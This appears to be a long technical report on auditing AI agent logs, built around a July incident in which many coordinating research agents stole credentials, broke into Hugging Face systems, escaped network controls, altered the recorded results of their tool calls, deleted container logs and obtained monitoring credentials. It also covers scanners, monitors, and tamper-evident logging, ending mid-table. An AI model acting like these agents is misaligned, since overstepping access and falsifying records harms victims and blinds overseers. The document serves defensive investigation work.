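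Another difficulty is that changing one step lets the agent remake all its later choices. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the model choose again at a given step from the same context and compares the outcomes. In the twelve-line log, choosing again at line 1 might often prevent the upload, but only because the agent would also remake later, more important choices. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. If the agent nearly always uses T once it has read it, that step is line 4. Lines 10 to 12 would get no blame, although the upload needed all three, because the rule identifies the choice that committed the agent rather than the successful path.

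Sometimes two choices cause harm only together. Changing either one prevents the harm, so each seems fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over combinations of other steps that are held fixed or chosen again. In an artificial run where two of the three steps were both needed for the harm, the method gave those two 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about zero. Shah tested this only on artificial runs with known causes, and left out tools that have real effects. An investigator replaying an attack would have to simulate those tools, or the replay could repeat the harm.

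A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have hidden the problem. They differed from the original run in 9 states when 5 per cent of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20 per cent did. The saved states left out the position in the random-number sequence, and restoring it too removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a model, and models add variation of their own. Shah notes that models run on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even on their most predictable setting.

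When nothing can be rerun, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model predict what would have followed, so the investigator again has to rely on judgement. About 95 per cent of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it, so they couldn't have tested how those agents would have acted without a particular message or refusal.

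### Paths that cross from one agent to another

Suppose two agents split the actions in the twelve-line log. The first carries out lines 1 to 9 and posts T on a message board. The second reads the message and carries out lines 10 to 12. The first run contains a stolen token and some refusals, but no data leaves. The second run sends D to an outside address, but its record contains no theft because another agent supplied the token. A monitor that looks for a single run containing both the theft of a secret and an upload would flag neither, and a backward trace from the upload would stop at the message.

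The July path was divided this way. The table shows part of the path as Wijk and colleagues reconstructed it, and identifies the agents by the names they used for themselves.

| Time (UTC) | Agent | What it did | What it gave the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Found a dataset that it couldn't open | A request for credentials |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | 38148c | Found working credentials | The credentials |
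| 11 July, about 04:40 | 38148c | Got a Hugging Face server to return its own data | The discovery |
| Later that morning | CURRENT | Reproduced the technique | A working copy |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | JAN183411 | Ran a command on a Hugging Face machine | Deeper access, and assignments for other agents |

Some of these runs, especially the last, would look suspicious on their own, but a reviewer who saw only the first would find a request and no intrusion. Comparing every run with every other would be impractical because 1,200 runs form about 719,000 pairs.

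Overseers can use messages to choose which runs to connect. Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, started from about 1.2 million entries on the board. Many were fragments of files, and the team reassembled them into more than 70,000 messages and files. They then relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them combine separate transcripts into a connected account.

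The team checked their coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, however, so the team estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' actions on the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. An investigator needs a reliable order of actions to tell whether an agent made a discovery independently or read about it first.

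Tracing messages also revealed instructions that agents had received from other agents. One agent with a large budget coordinated much of the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. A reviewer who looked at only one of those nine runs might mistake the assignment for the agent's own idea.

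Failed runs also passed information to other runs. Some agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Several of these runs crashed or ended early after supplying information about how to cheat. An investigator who kept only the successful runs would have missed these contributions. The coordinator also asked for negative results. When other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test they were trying to cheat, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

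A message that an agent read is only a possible cause of its later actions. Opening the board could put many messages into an agent's context at once. A copied credential can show which message the agent used, but a general suggestion may leave no string to match. Agents also exchanged some files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, where a search of the main board wouldn't find them. The team used AI agents for much of the tracing, and some of those agents made errors. If each message shared an identifier with the actions that wrote and read it, investigators could look up many of these links instead of reconstructing them.

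## Can language models read the logs for us?

The team that traced messages between agents in July had other AI agents do most of the reading, and investigators with records of that size have little choice but to do the same. Their basic tool is a *scanner*, a program or language model that searches transcripts for a stated pattern. The simplest scanners look for fixed phrases such as "permission denied". A language model can also look for behavior with no fixed wording, such as an agent using a secret it was never meant to have.

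### From a question to a scanner

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe current practice at AISI, METR and several other organisations. Applied to the twelve-line log, the core of their method goes like this:

1. Ask about something the record can show. "Did the agent do harm?" is too vague. "Did the agent use a password or token that it found in an earlier result?" should lead to line 10.
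2. Read some transcripts by hand, both short and long, to learn what the pattern looks like and what could be mistaken for it.
3. Split long transcripts into pieces, or give the model only the relevant parts, such as the commands and their results.
4. Have the model explain its reasoning and cite the lines it relied on before it gives a verdict.
5. Have people label a set of transcripts without seeing the scanner's answers, and compare the two.
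6. Read a sample of what the scanner didn't flag, to look for misses.

Splitting the log helps because models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text, but it can also hide the pattern. If the first piece ends at line 6, the model that reads line 10 isn't given line 4, so T looks like any other token. To avoid this, the pieces have to overlap generously, or the software has to carry forward a list of the secrets found so far.

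The citations matter because scanners sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript. If a scanner cites lines 4 and 10, a person can check its answer in seconds. A program can also confirm that the cited lines exist, but not that they support the answer.

The guide's example is a scanner that detects when a model refuses to do a hacking exercise. The researchers first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models also refused in many other words. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories. In early trials, the language model sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote its instructions. On 400 labelled samples, the scanner chose the right category 99 per cent of the time.

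That score is excellent, but the target was fairly easy because refusals are usually obvious and one researcher could label the samples alone. From the errors, the researchers also learned that some agents had quietly given up, saying the task couldn't be solved. They widened their definition to include these cases and tested the scanner on the same validation set again. This second test is weaker evidence than a test on new samples, because they based the new definition on mistakes in that set.

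### Checking for misses when harm is rare

This kind of validation works poorly for decisive actions, because random samples seldom contain any. In the earlier example, 20 of the 17,600 actions are decisive. If a team labels a random sample of 400, there is a 63 per cent chance that it contains no decisive actions, and the team then can't estimate recall. Reading a sample of the actions the scanner didn't flag has the same weakness.

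Even a perfect result on known cases leaves a lot of doubt. If the scanner flagged all 20 decisive actions, its true miss rate on similar actions could still be as high as 14 per cent. To run this test, the team would also need to have found all 20 already, so it wouldn't need the scanner for that log.

Dubois and colleagues suggest three ways to get more examples of a rare pattern. A team can scan a larger collection of logs, create artificial cases, or run a broad scanner first and have people label what it flags. For example, a team that wants to find agents that looked up an answer might have the broad scanner flag every use of the internet.

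The third method can overstate recall because it tests the narrow scanner only on cases that the broad one caught. If the broad scanner catches 80 per cent of the harmful cases and the narrow one catches 95 per cent of those, the measured recall will be 95 per cent, but the two together find only 76 per cent of all harmful cases. Artificial cases can also mislead, because they may be easier to spot than natural ones, as the inserted errors in the previous section were.

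A team can also run the scanner several times, or use several models, and have a person read the cases where the results disagree. This is an easy way to find unclear cases, but it won't reveal a case that every model misses. The team has to repeat the validation whenever it changes the model, because a new model may respond to the same instructions differently.

### Long transcripts and many judges

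Dubois and colleagues list the effect of transcript length on a scanner's reliability as an open question. The results on long failed runs in the previous section suggest that length matters a great deal, since the best method on LongRCA Bench found the exact decisive step in fewer than a quarter of runs. Finding that step is harder than noticing a refusal, but it is closer to what someone investigating an attack needs to do.

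One response is to make a model's judgements easier to check. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package, developed mainly at AISI, that turns a long run into a report on a single timeline. Some of its scanners only extract recorded facts, such as how much text each step used or when the agent's software condensed its context. Others use language models to label what the agent was doing. Each label links back to the steps it came from, and the package records which model gave each answer.

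The team demonstrated the package on a research project carried out by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. The run produced about 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The main agent made 554 tool calls and handed work to sub-agents 79 times. The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper could easily miss this.

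Sub-agents generated 89 per cent of those tokens, which is the most important detail for an investigator. One of the package's standard scanners labels each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. A sub-agent told to "look for documentation" would get a harmless label even if it searched for passwords. Someone looking for a successful harmful path would need to add a scanner that reads the sub-agents' actions.

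The package can have one model judge a transcript once or several times, or have a group of models judge it. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement shows only that a judgement is stable, and that someone must compare it with an expert's to learn whether it is right. They also worry about how many choices an analyst makes, including the model, the categories and the unit of text to judge. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce. If the analyst records these choices, another team can vary them and check whether the finding holds.

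### Hugging Face's log in hours

Hugging Face used language models twice in July, first for triage. A model sorted the company's security signals from the daily noise, and the correlation between those signals revealed the compromise. This is evidence that such triage can detect an agent's campaign, though it didn't stop the campaign quickly. The last recovered action came about 46 hours after the first command on a Hugging Face machine, which ran on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend response had been slower.

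Hugging Face also used analysis agents to reconstruct the attack from the full log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted technical traces, listed the credentials involved, and separated real effects from what the company called decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work usually takes days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models through their providers' online services. Investigating an attack means submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The company recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it.

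Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators at OpenAI, similarly ran into the company's own filters against hacking when they began their analysis. OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those filters, which they call crucial to their work. An attacked company without its own hardware or a model provider willing to make an exception could lose its first hours to refusals.

The speed is easy to believe, but the comparison with days is the company's own estimate, and its disclosure gives no error rate for the reconstruction. The best outside check came from OpenAI's investigation, which independently found two of the credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. That finding supports the list of credentials, but it is weaker evidence for the order of events, and the two companies' accounts of the launchpad differ by hours.

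In such a reconstruction, what an agent did is much easier to check than why it did it. An investigator can ask the service that issued a credential whether it was real, and can decode a piece of attack code again and compare the results. But calling an action a "decoy" implies an intention to mislead people, and when Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' written reasoning, they found only rare and weak signs of trying to avoid human attention. Many of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts, and an analysis based only on actions would have trouble telling the difference.

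### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript had been only that long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours.

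They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, spending about $400,000 in model credits that OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, including repeated passes and the analysis of the message board. By the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute. At that limit, one pass over 1,300 transcripts of five million tokens each would take about 16 minutes, so the slow part was checking the results.

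Their main method was 12 *sweeps*, scanners that each looked for one kind of behaviour in every transcript. For each stretch of text, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. People read selected passages and checked what they could.

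The team's own checks showed that the sweeps were useful but unreliable. One search in the table used fixed text patterns instead of a model. "Altered results" means that an agent had changed what its transcript recorded for a command.

| What the team searched for | First result | What further checking showed |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No altered results noticed | Follow-up work found some, which led to a new sweep |
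| Altered results | 96 transcripts | The sweep had missed several others |
| Agents that considered warning a person | 10 cases | Only 3 to 6 were real |
| Agents interested in altering their transcripts | At least 20% of agents | About 50% in earlier estimates with looser criteria |
| Traps set to learn how the scorer worked (text patterns) | 351 messages | Probably mostly false |

The fourth row shows how much the wording of a question can matter. The searches used different definitions of interest, so neither 20 nor 50 per cent is necessarily wrong. But someone who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of the agents from someone who saw only the second.

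The first row is more worrying for anyone looking for a rare action. The team had asked the scanner about deception in general, and it missed a specific form that appeared in dozens of transcripts. People found that form only by following up other results. If a single agent had altered its record once, the team might never have known to ask about it.

The analysis agents also made mistakes that were harder to count. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The team's first search for who wrote 15 messages related to the attack found three of the authors in the transcripts it had at the time. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

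Some errors came from analysis agents siding with the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and described it as a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent, using the same model, to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

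Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have caught one. An investigator with a choice of models could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model repeat the most important searches.

The analysis agents' work was much better where the team could test it against known answers. The agents helped build the method for estimating when each action took place. The team tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The worst error was about nine hours, and the test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times. The team had no similar way to measure errors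 in a summary of an agent's motives.

Like the log, the analysis agents' reports were too long to read. They ran to well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 sweeps, the team didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors and written more useful reports. They also judge that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Both judgements seem right. The comparison with a careful human reader affects how much we should trust any one finding, but nobody was going to spend 65,000 hours doing the investigation without AI. The most trustworthy findings are those that a person traced back to the transcripts, such as one agent passing a credential to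 another.

### Language models that follow a provenance graph

A model can also decide which connections to follow in a provenance graph. MINOS, the system whose definition of an attack graph appeared earlier, divides this work among several language-model agents. Wang and colleagues start it from one event that they know to be malicious, and it then repeats the following cycle:

1. A planner considers what the attacker probably did before the events found so far, and asks for matching events.
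2. A second agent turns the request into a database query and counts the matches before fetching them. If there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow its request.
3. For each event, one agent argues that it is part of the attack and another argues that it is harmless. A third agent decides.
4. A memory agent adds the confirmed events to a short account of the attack and to a list of the stages it has gone through.

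The cycle ends when the planner concludes that it has found how the attacker got in, when 20 rounds have added nothing, or after 75 rounds. The count in step 2 guards against dependence explosion by stopping the system from fetching everything that a busy process ever touched. The argument in step 3 addresses a model's tendency to go along with what its prompt implies. In a security investigation, the prompt implies that something is wrong, so a single model flags too many harmless events. In the METR investigation, the text was full of an attacker's justifications, and the model was too forgiving. An agent told to argue the other side might have helped there too.

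Wang and colleagues tested the system on 14 staged attacks from public datasets, including the DARPA recordings. Each attack had 24 edges to find on average. The table compares MINOS with NoDoze, DepImpact, and a single agent that had the same database and reference material.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Edges returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 72% | 14% | 129 |
| DepImpact | 66% | 24% | 68 |
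| Single language-model agent | 40% | 15% | 120 |
| MINOS | 92% | 64% | 35 |

An analyst using MINOS would receive about 22 true edges and 13 false ones, few enough to read. Giving a capable model a large log and a search tool is not enough. The single agent, which worked this way, used one of the same models as MINOS but did worse than the older methods at finding the attack. On the recording called Trace, it ran out of context and stopped after finding less than a quarter of the attack. On some of the other recordings, an early mistake led it to follow harmless events, and it returned up to 200 edges.

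These results probably make MINOS look somewhat better than it is. Each trace began from the last malicious event in the answer key, whereas an analyst would have to find and confirm a starting point first. DARPA also published accounts of its attacks years ago, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. That exposure can't explain the whole result, since the single agent would have had the same advantage.

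MINOS also relies heavily on attacks following familiar stages. Without its list of stages, its precision fell from 64 to 28 per cent. In one attack, a technique that belonged to several stages made the system stop too soon and miss a quarter of the edges. The twelve-line attack could cause similar trouble because it has no break-in for the planner to find.

The choice of model matters for defenders who want to run everything on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. When the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took over every role except writing queries, recall was 88 per cent and precision 55 per cent. When a small open-weight model wrote the queries instead, recall fell to 45 per cent and precision to 15 per cent. Each combination in this comparison still used an OpenAI model for at least one role, so the results don't show how well a system using only open-weight models would work.

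MINOS took about 21 minutes per trace on average, while NoDoze and DepImpact finished within seconds. That is fast for an investigation that might take a person days, but far too slow for sorting every alert. Mistakes are also easier to catch in tracing than in triage. An analyst can see and discard a harmless edge that MINOS added, but a model that wrongly closes an alert removes the case from view, as happened to several real attacks in the triage test described earlier.

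### Would OpenAI's monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI now uses language models to read its agents' written reasoning and actions during training, evaluation and internal coding work. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security. OpenAI says this system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

The timing is plausible. The first Hugging Face machine returned its credentials at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then, agents had been using the main message board since the evening of 8 July, and at least one had got around the network controls and reached the internet. A model reading the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to find, since OpenAI describes them as highly explicit in it, even about attempts to deceive the scorer.

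But replaying a known incident is a weak test of recall. OpenAI says hindsight has made its retrospective reviews better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. If its live monitor has improved in the same way, its performance on July's records will overstate how well it would detect an attack that looked different.

The July campaign was also unusually easy to notice because so many agents took part. More than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor that recognised only one in 20 of them would still have a 92 per cent chance of flagging at least one, if its errors were independent, but it would miss a lone agent 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI's statement could therefore be true even if the monitor misses most misbehaving runs.

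The statement also leaves out how often the monitor would have paged staff about something harmless. Suppose it reads a million runs a week. If it wrongly pages staff about one harmless run in 100,000, they will get about ten false pages a week. At one in 1,000, they will get about 1,000 a week, or six an hour, and will have 30 minutes after each page to decide whether to pause the work. Either monitor could have caught the July activity a day early, but staff would probably still be paying attention only to the one with fewer false pages.

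Counting false alarms also wouldn't show how well a monitor singles out serious cases, because many correct flags may be about minor misconduct. OpenAI found that cheating rose during the training that led to the July model, and that it mostly consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's history. A monitor that flags cheating would be right to flag those runs, but staff would still have to pick out the rare one that was breaking into another company. OpenAI pages people at any hour only for the most severe alerts, so its system needs to judge severity well.

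Two of OpenAI's other retrospective claims have the same gap. It says the filters in its public products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks agents to write working attacks, so the filters would presumably also flag agents that stayed within the rules. OpenAI also says that in preliminary tests, a second model that reviews actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. This is more informative because it concerns particular actions, but a reader would also need to know how many harmless actions the model flagged. Anthropic published both figures for its own classifier, which made the earlier estimate of its precision possible.

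Later incidents can be a fairer test than July's. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in September that the company now monitors all its training runs. On the day of his interview, OpenAI reported another incident in which agents had reached the public internet, the first since it took preventive measures. Whether and how soon the monitor flagged those agents would be better evidence than any replay, because nobody could have adjusted the monitor to fit that incident beforehand.

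OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with several layers. The first layer is a set of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow before people respond. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which can measure recall, and with audits of its current internal traffic. The audits are the natural source for the missing false-alert rate, because nearly all of that traffic should be harmless.

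## What must a log contain to make an agent's actions auditable?

An agent's actions are *auditable* if someone who wasn't there can use the records to establish who did what, in what order and with what effect, and can also check that the records are reliable. The July records fell short in several ways, and most of the requirements for a better log follow from those gaps.

### Gaps in the July records

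The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't feasibly recover all of them in the time available. The team estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in the date on a web server's reply. Many of these moments existed only because agents had reached the internet without permission, so the method would work less well on agents that stayed offline. Storing the time of each action takes only a few bytes and would have made these estimates unnecessary.

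Many transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because of resets in the isolated containers where the agents ran their commands. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from the transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages there under its own name and wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The team estimated that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board. A reset can erase a log kept inside the container, so the log has to be stored elsewhere.

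In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of at least one tool call so that it didn't match what the machine had done. The team found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. These statements seem to conflict, because the team found the altered records in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. They could both be true if the monitors read a different log, or if false results went into the stored log and nobody changed it afterwards, but neither account establishes whether either of these happened.

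The agents also shared a credential for OpenAI's package server, which OpenAI had designed many research workloads to use. A log of the credential used for each request therefore couldn't show which agent was responsible. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 9 July agents had obtained anonymous access tokens, which presumably didn't identify the agent either. The agents also had trouble identifying one another. By the end of 13 July, 19 of them had published cryptographic keys on the message board, which let others check who had signed a message.

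The lack of a common identifier made it harder for OpenAI and Hugging Face to connect their investigations. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. The companies didn't match their cases until 20 July, using the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside storage account. They might have connected the cases on 17 July from the server name alone if Hugging Face had already found it and someone had mentioned it.

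Hugging Face also needed the content of the agents' actions to reconstruct the attack. According to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents had encrypted many payloads and split them into pieces, and the company deciphered most of them with a language model. It could not have done so if the logs had recorded only the size of each payload.

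### A record for line 10

At line 10 of the twelve-line log, the agent presents token T and receives dataset D. A record of that action, with invented values, could look like this.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent | Run 417, agent A, with the versions of the model and the agent's software | Who acted? |
| Number and time | Action 10, sent at 10:05:12.48 UTC and answered at 10:05:12.91 | What could have influenced it, and what could it have influenced? |
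| Parent action | The model call that chose this request | What started it? |
| Inputs used | T, from the result of action 4 | Where did the agent get what it needed? |
| Full request | The complete text, with T replaced by its hash | What did the agent ask for? |
| Credential used | The hash of T, which the service had issued to a backup program | Whose access did the agent use? |
| Full result | Code 200 and a 48 MB file, stored under its hash | What did the agent receive? |
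| Effect on the target | The service's own record: released D, 48 MB, request 88213 | Did the action work? |

The parent action is the model call, whose prompt contained the results of all nine earlier lines, while the inputs field points only to line 4. The agent's software can often fill in this field by searching earlier results for any token or file name that appears in the new request. If T had come from the message board, the field would point to the message, which an overseer could trace to the other agent's action. An empty field would mean only that the software found no match, and something earlier could still have influenced the request.

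Each record must identify the run as well as the credential. If every run has its own credential, overseers can identify the run from a service's log even when the agent's software recorded nothing. But if the agent uses a stolen credential, the service's log will name the wrong party. In this example, the log would show the backup program collecting D, as it might every night, and only the run number would show that an agent had done it.

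The last field needs the service's cooperation. If the service belongs to another company, the request number at least lets the two owners compare records later. They can also compare hashes of stolen tokens without sending each other the tokens. This is safe for long random tokens but not for short passwords, since somebody could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

Such records are small. At about one kilobyte each, records for all 17,613 actions in the July log would take up about 18 MB, not counting the results.

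### OpenTelemetry and the 2025 list

Some of these fields are already common. Dubois and colleagues describe logs that hold prompts, responses, tool calls, tool outputs, times and error codes, and sometimes file operations and network requests. But different products may record these fields under different names, which makes the logs hard to combine.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for records of what software does. Its basic unit, the *span*, records one operation's start and end, and usually the parent operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the facts to record when a program creates or calls an agent. Its companion, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers calls to a model that produce a response or a tool request.

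The table compares the agent conventions with the information that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for investigators.

| Field for line 10 | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Ezell and colleagues' list |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent | Agent and conversation identifiers, where available | Session, user and model identifiers |
| Time | Start and end of each span | Timestamps |
| Parent action | One parent per span | Not listed |
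| Inputs used | The model's full input, if switched on | The model's full input and its reasoning |
| Credential used | Not listed | How the agent gained access to the tool |
| Full result | Type of error, if any; message content only if switched on | All outputs and tool responses |
| Effect on the target | Not listed | The tool's state before, during and after |

For an investigator, the biggest weakness of the OpenTelemetry conventions is that recording the model's instructions and the messages sent to it is optional and off by default. This is understandable, because prompts can contain private data. But a company that keeps the defaults would learn that an agent ran, for how long, and whether the run ended in an error, but not what the model had read. Lines 1 and 10 could look much the same, since neither returned an error.

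The conventions are also still changing. Their official status is "Development", so names and definitions aren't final. Greptime (2026), a database company's blog, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the AI conventions now have their own repository, and TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes that version as still in development. OpenTelemetry advises existing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two products in the same company may use different names for the same fact, and an investigator has to search for both.

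TrueFoundry also notes that the conventions cover the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and let a client pass identifying information to a server. The service in the example could then record the agent's run number alongside its own request number. This helps only if both client and server cooperate. An agent that sent its requests through a hijacked launchpad, as the July agents did, could leave out the run number.

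Ezell and colleagues ask for more, including the agent's software and settings, so that investigators can rebuild the conditions of an incident. Their list is especially useful for recording whose access the agent used and what happened to the target, the last two questions in the sample record. In their examples, an agent might gain access because the tool needs no login, the user or developer supplies a credential, or the agent creates its own account. After July, a record should also allow for credentials that were found or passed on.

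Neither source has a field that links an earlier result to a later action. An investigator with complete prompts and results could reconstruct many of these links, as the METR team did, but that took six days of work and a great deal of computing. If the software stores each link when the action happens, it takes almost no time or computing.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. Some of the July agents edited or deleted log files inside their containers. Others concluded that these files weren't the record that mattered, and Wijk and colleagues say they were correct. OpenAI's transcripts were stored elsewhere, which protected them from this kind of tampering, but they could still contain false results from a system the agent had already interfered with.

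A sound log therefore needs more than one recorder. For line 10, the agent's software can record the request, a network gateway can record the connection, and the service can record the release of D. An agent might falsify one of these records, but falsifying all three consistently would be much harder. Disagreements between the records are also useful evidence. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the operating system recorded a different one at that moment, someone should review the run.

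Agents must also be unable to access the logging system's credentials. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which had raised its alert less than three hours earlier. Having these credentials doesn't mean the agents disabled the tool, but it shows how quickly agents can gain the means to access a system that monitors them. A safer arrangement lets the agents' environment add log entries but ensures that no credential stored there can be used to change or delete existing ones.

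### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A *hash chain* makes later changes to a log visible. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every hash after it.

Real hashes are very long numbers, but a three-digit toy rule shows the idea. The rule converts each entry to a number, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the hash after line 9 is 500, and somebody later changes line 10 from "returns D" to "refused", which changes its number from 417 to 418.

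| Line | Entry's number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417, changed to 418 | 917 | 918 |
| 11 | 256 | 683 | 714 |
| 12 | 903 | 076 | 037 |

Anyone who had noted the final hash, 076, would see that the log had changed. They would also notice if line 11 were deleted, because the final hash would become 330. It would be easy to invent a different entry that produced the same hash under the toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a good real hash function.

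An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes. To prevent this, the logging program has to regularly send the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach. Entries written since it last sent a hash are still unprotected.

Checking a single entry in a chain means recalculating every hash from that entry to the next trusted one. A *Merkle tree* makes this faster by combining hashes in pairs. For the four decisive lines, 4, 10, 11 and 12, the program hashes each line, combines the hashes of lines 4 and 10 and those of lines 11 and 12, then combines the two results into a single hash called the *root*. To prove that line 10 belongs to the log, someone supplies line 10, the hash of line 4, and the combined hash of lines 11 and 12. The checker uses these to recalculate the root and compares it with a trusted copy. The proof grows slowly with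 the length of the log, so a log of 17,613 entries would need only 15 supplied hashes, or about 480 bytes at a typical hash length.

### Proofs for a whole trace

A Merkle proof can show that an entry is in the log, but not that a search returned every relevant entry. Song and colleagues designed vCause to solve this problem for traces through a provenance graph. They consider a company that stores its logs with a cloud provider and asks the provider to run the trace. An intruder might have altered the logs, or the provider might have quietly dropped some to save space, since 100 computers can produce 50 GB of logs a day.

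The system adds two kinds of proof to the graph. It keeps a Merkle tree of all versions of each file or process in chronological order, and another tree that combines the roots of these trees. Because the versions are in order, the provider can prove that it returned the latest version of the archive before a given time.

The system also gives each node a hash that depends on the hashes of the nodes leading into it. If the graph records the links for T and D, the archive's hash depends on D's, and D's depends on the hash of the configuration file that revealed T. If the provider left line 4 out of the trace, the hash the investigator calculates for the archive would no longer match. Similar hashes cover forward traces, but they are harder to maintain because each new event can affect the forward traces of many earlier nodes. The system therefore divides the graph into small segments and updates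 only the one that changed.

The system adds little overhead. The monitored computers slowed by less than 1 per cent in tests with two web servers and a set of heavy calculations. In the cloud, producing the proofs added 3.36 per cent to the time for forward traces and 8.92 per cent for backward traces. The paper's summary gives only the lower figure, but the higher one applies to an investigator who starts from an upload, because that requires a backward trace. On the OpTC recording, the proofs added 1.1 GB to a graph of nearly 16 GB per computer, or about 7 per cent. The system processed 25 million events from the six-day recording in about two minutes.

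At these prices, cost is a weak reason to leave such proofs out. The more serious limitation is that Song and colleagues assume other methods will protect the log while the monitored computer is still collecting it. The July agents gained full control of some of the machines they attacked, and an intruder with that much control could interfere with the log before the computer signed any of it.

### False and missing entries

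These proofs protect an entry only once it is in the log. If the agent's software had recorded line 10 as "refused" from the start, a hash chain would have preserved the false entry. The tool calls in the July transcripts may have been altered before they were logged, in which case every one of those transcripts would have passed a hash-chain check.

If the program numbers the log entries, a later deletion leaves a gap in the sequence. An action that nobody recorded leaves no gap, so overseers can find it only by comparing the log with another record of the same events.

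Wijk and colleagues did this when they searched their transcripts for the authors of 100 random messages from the board.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
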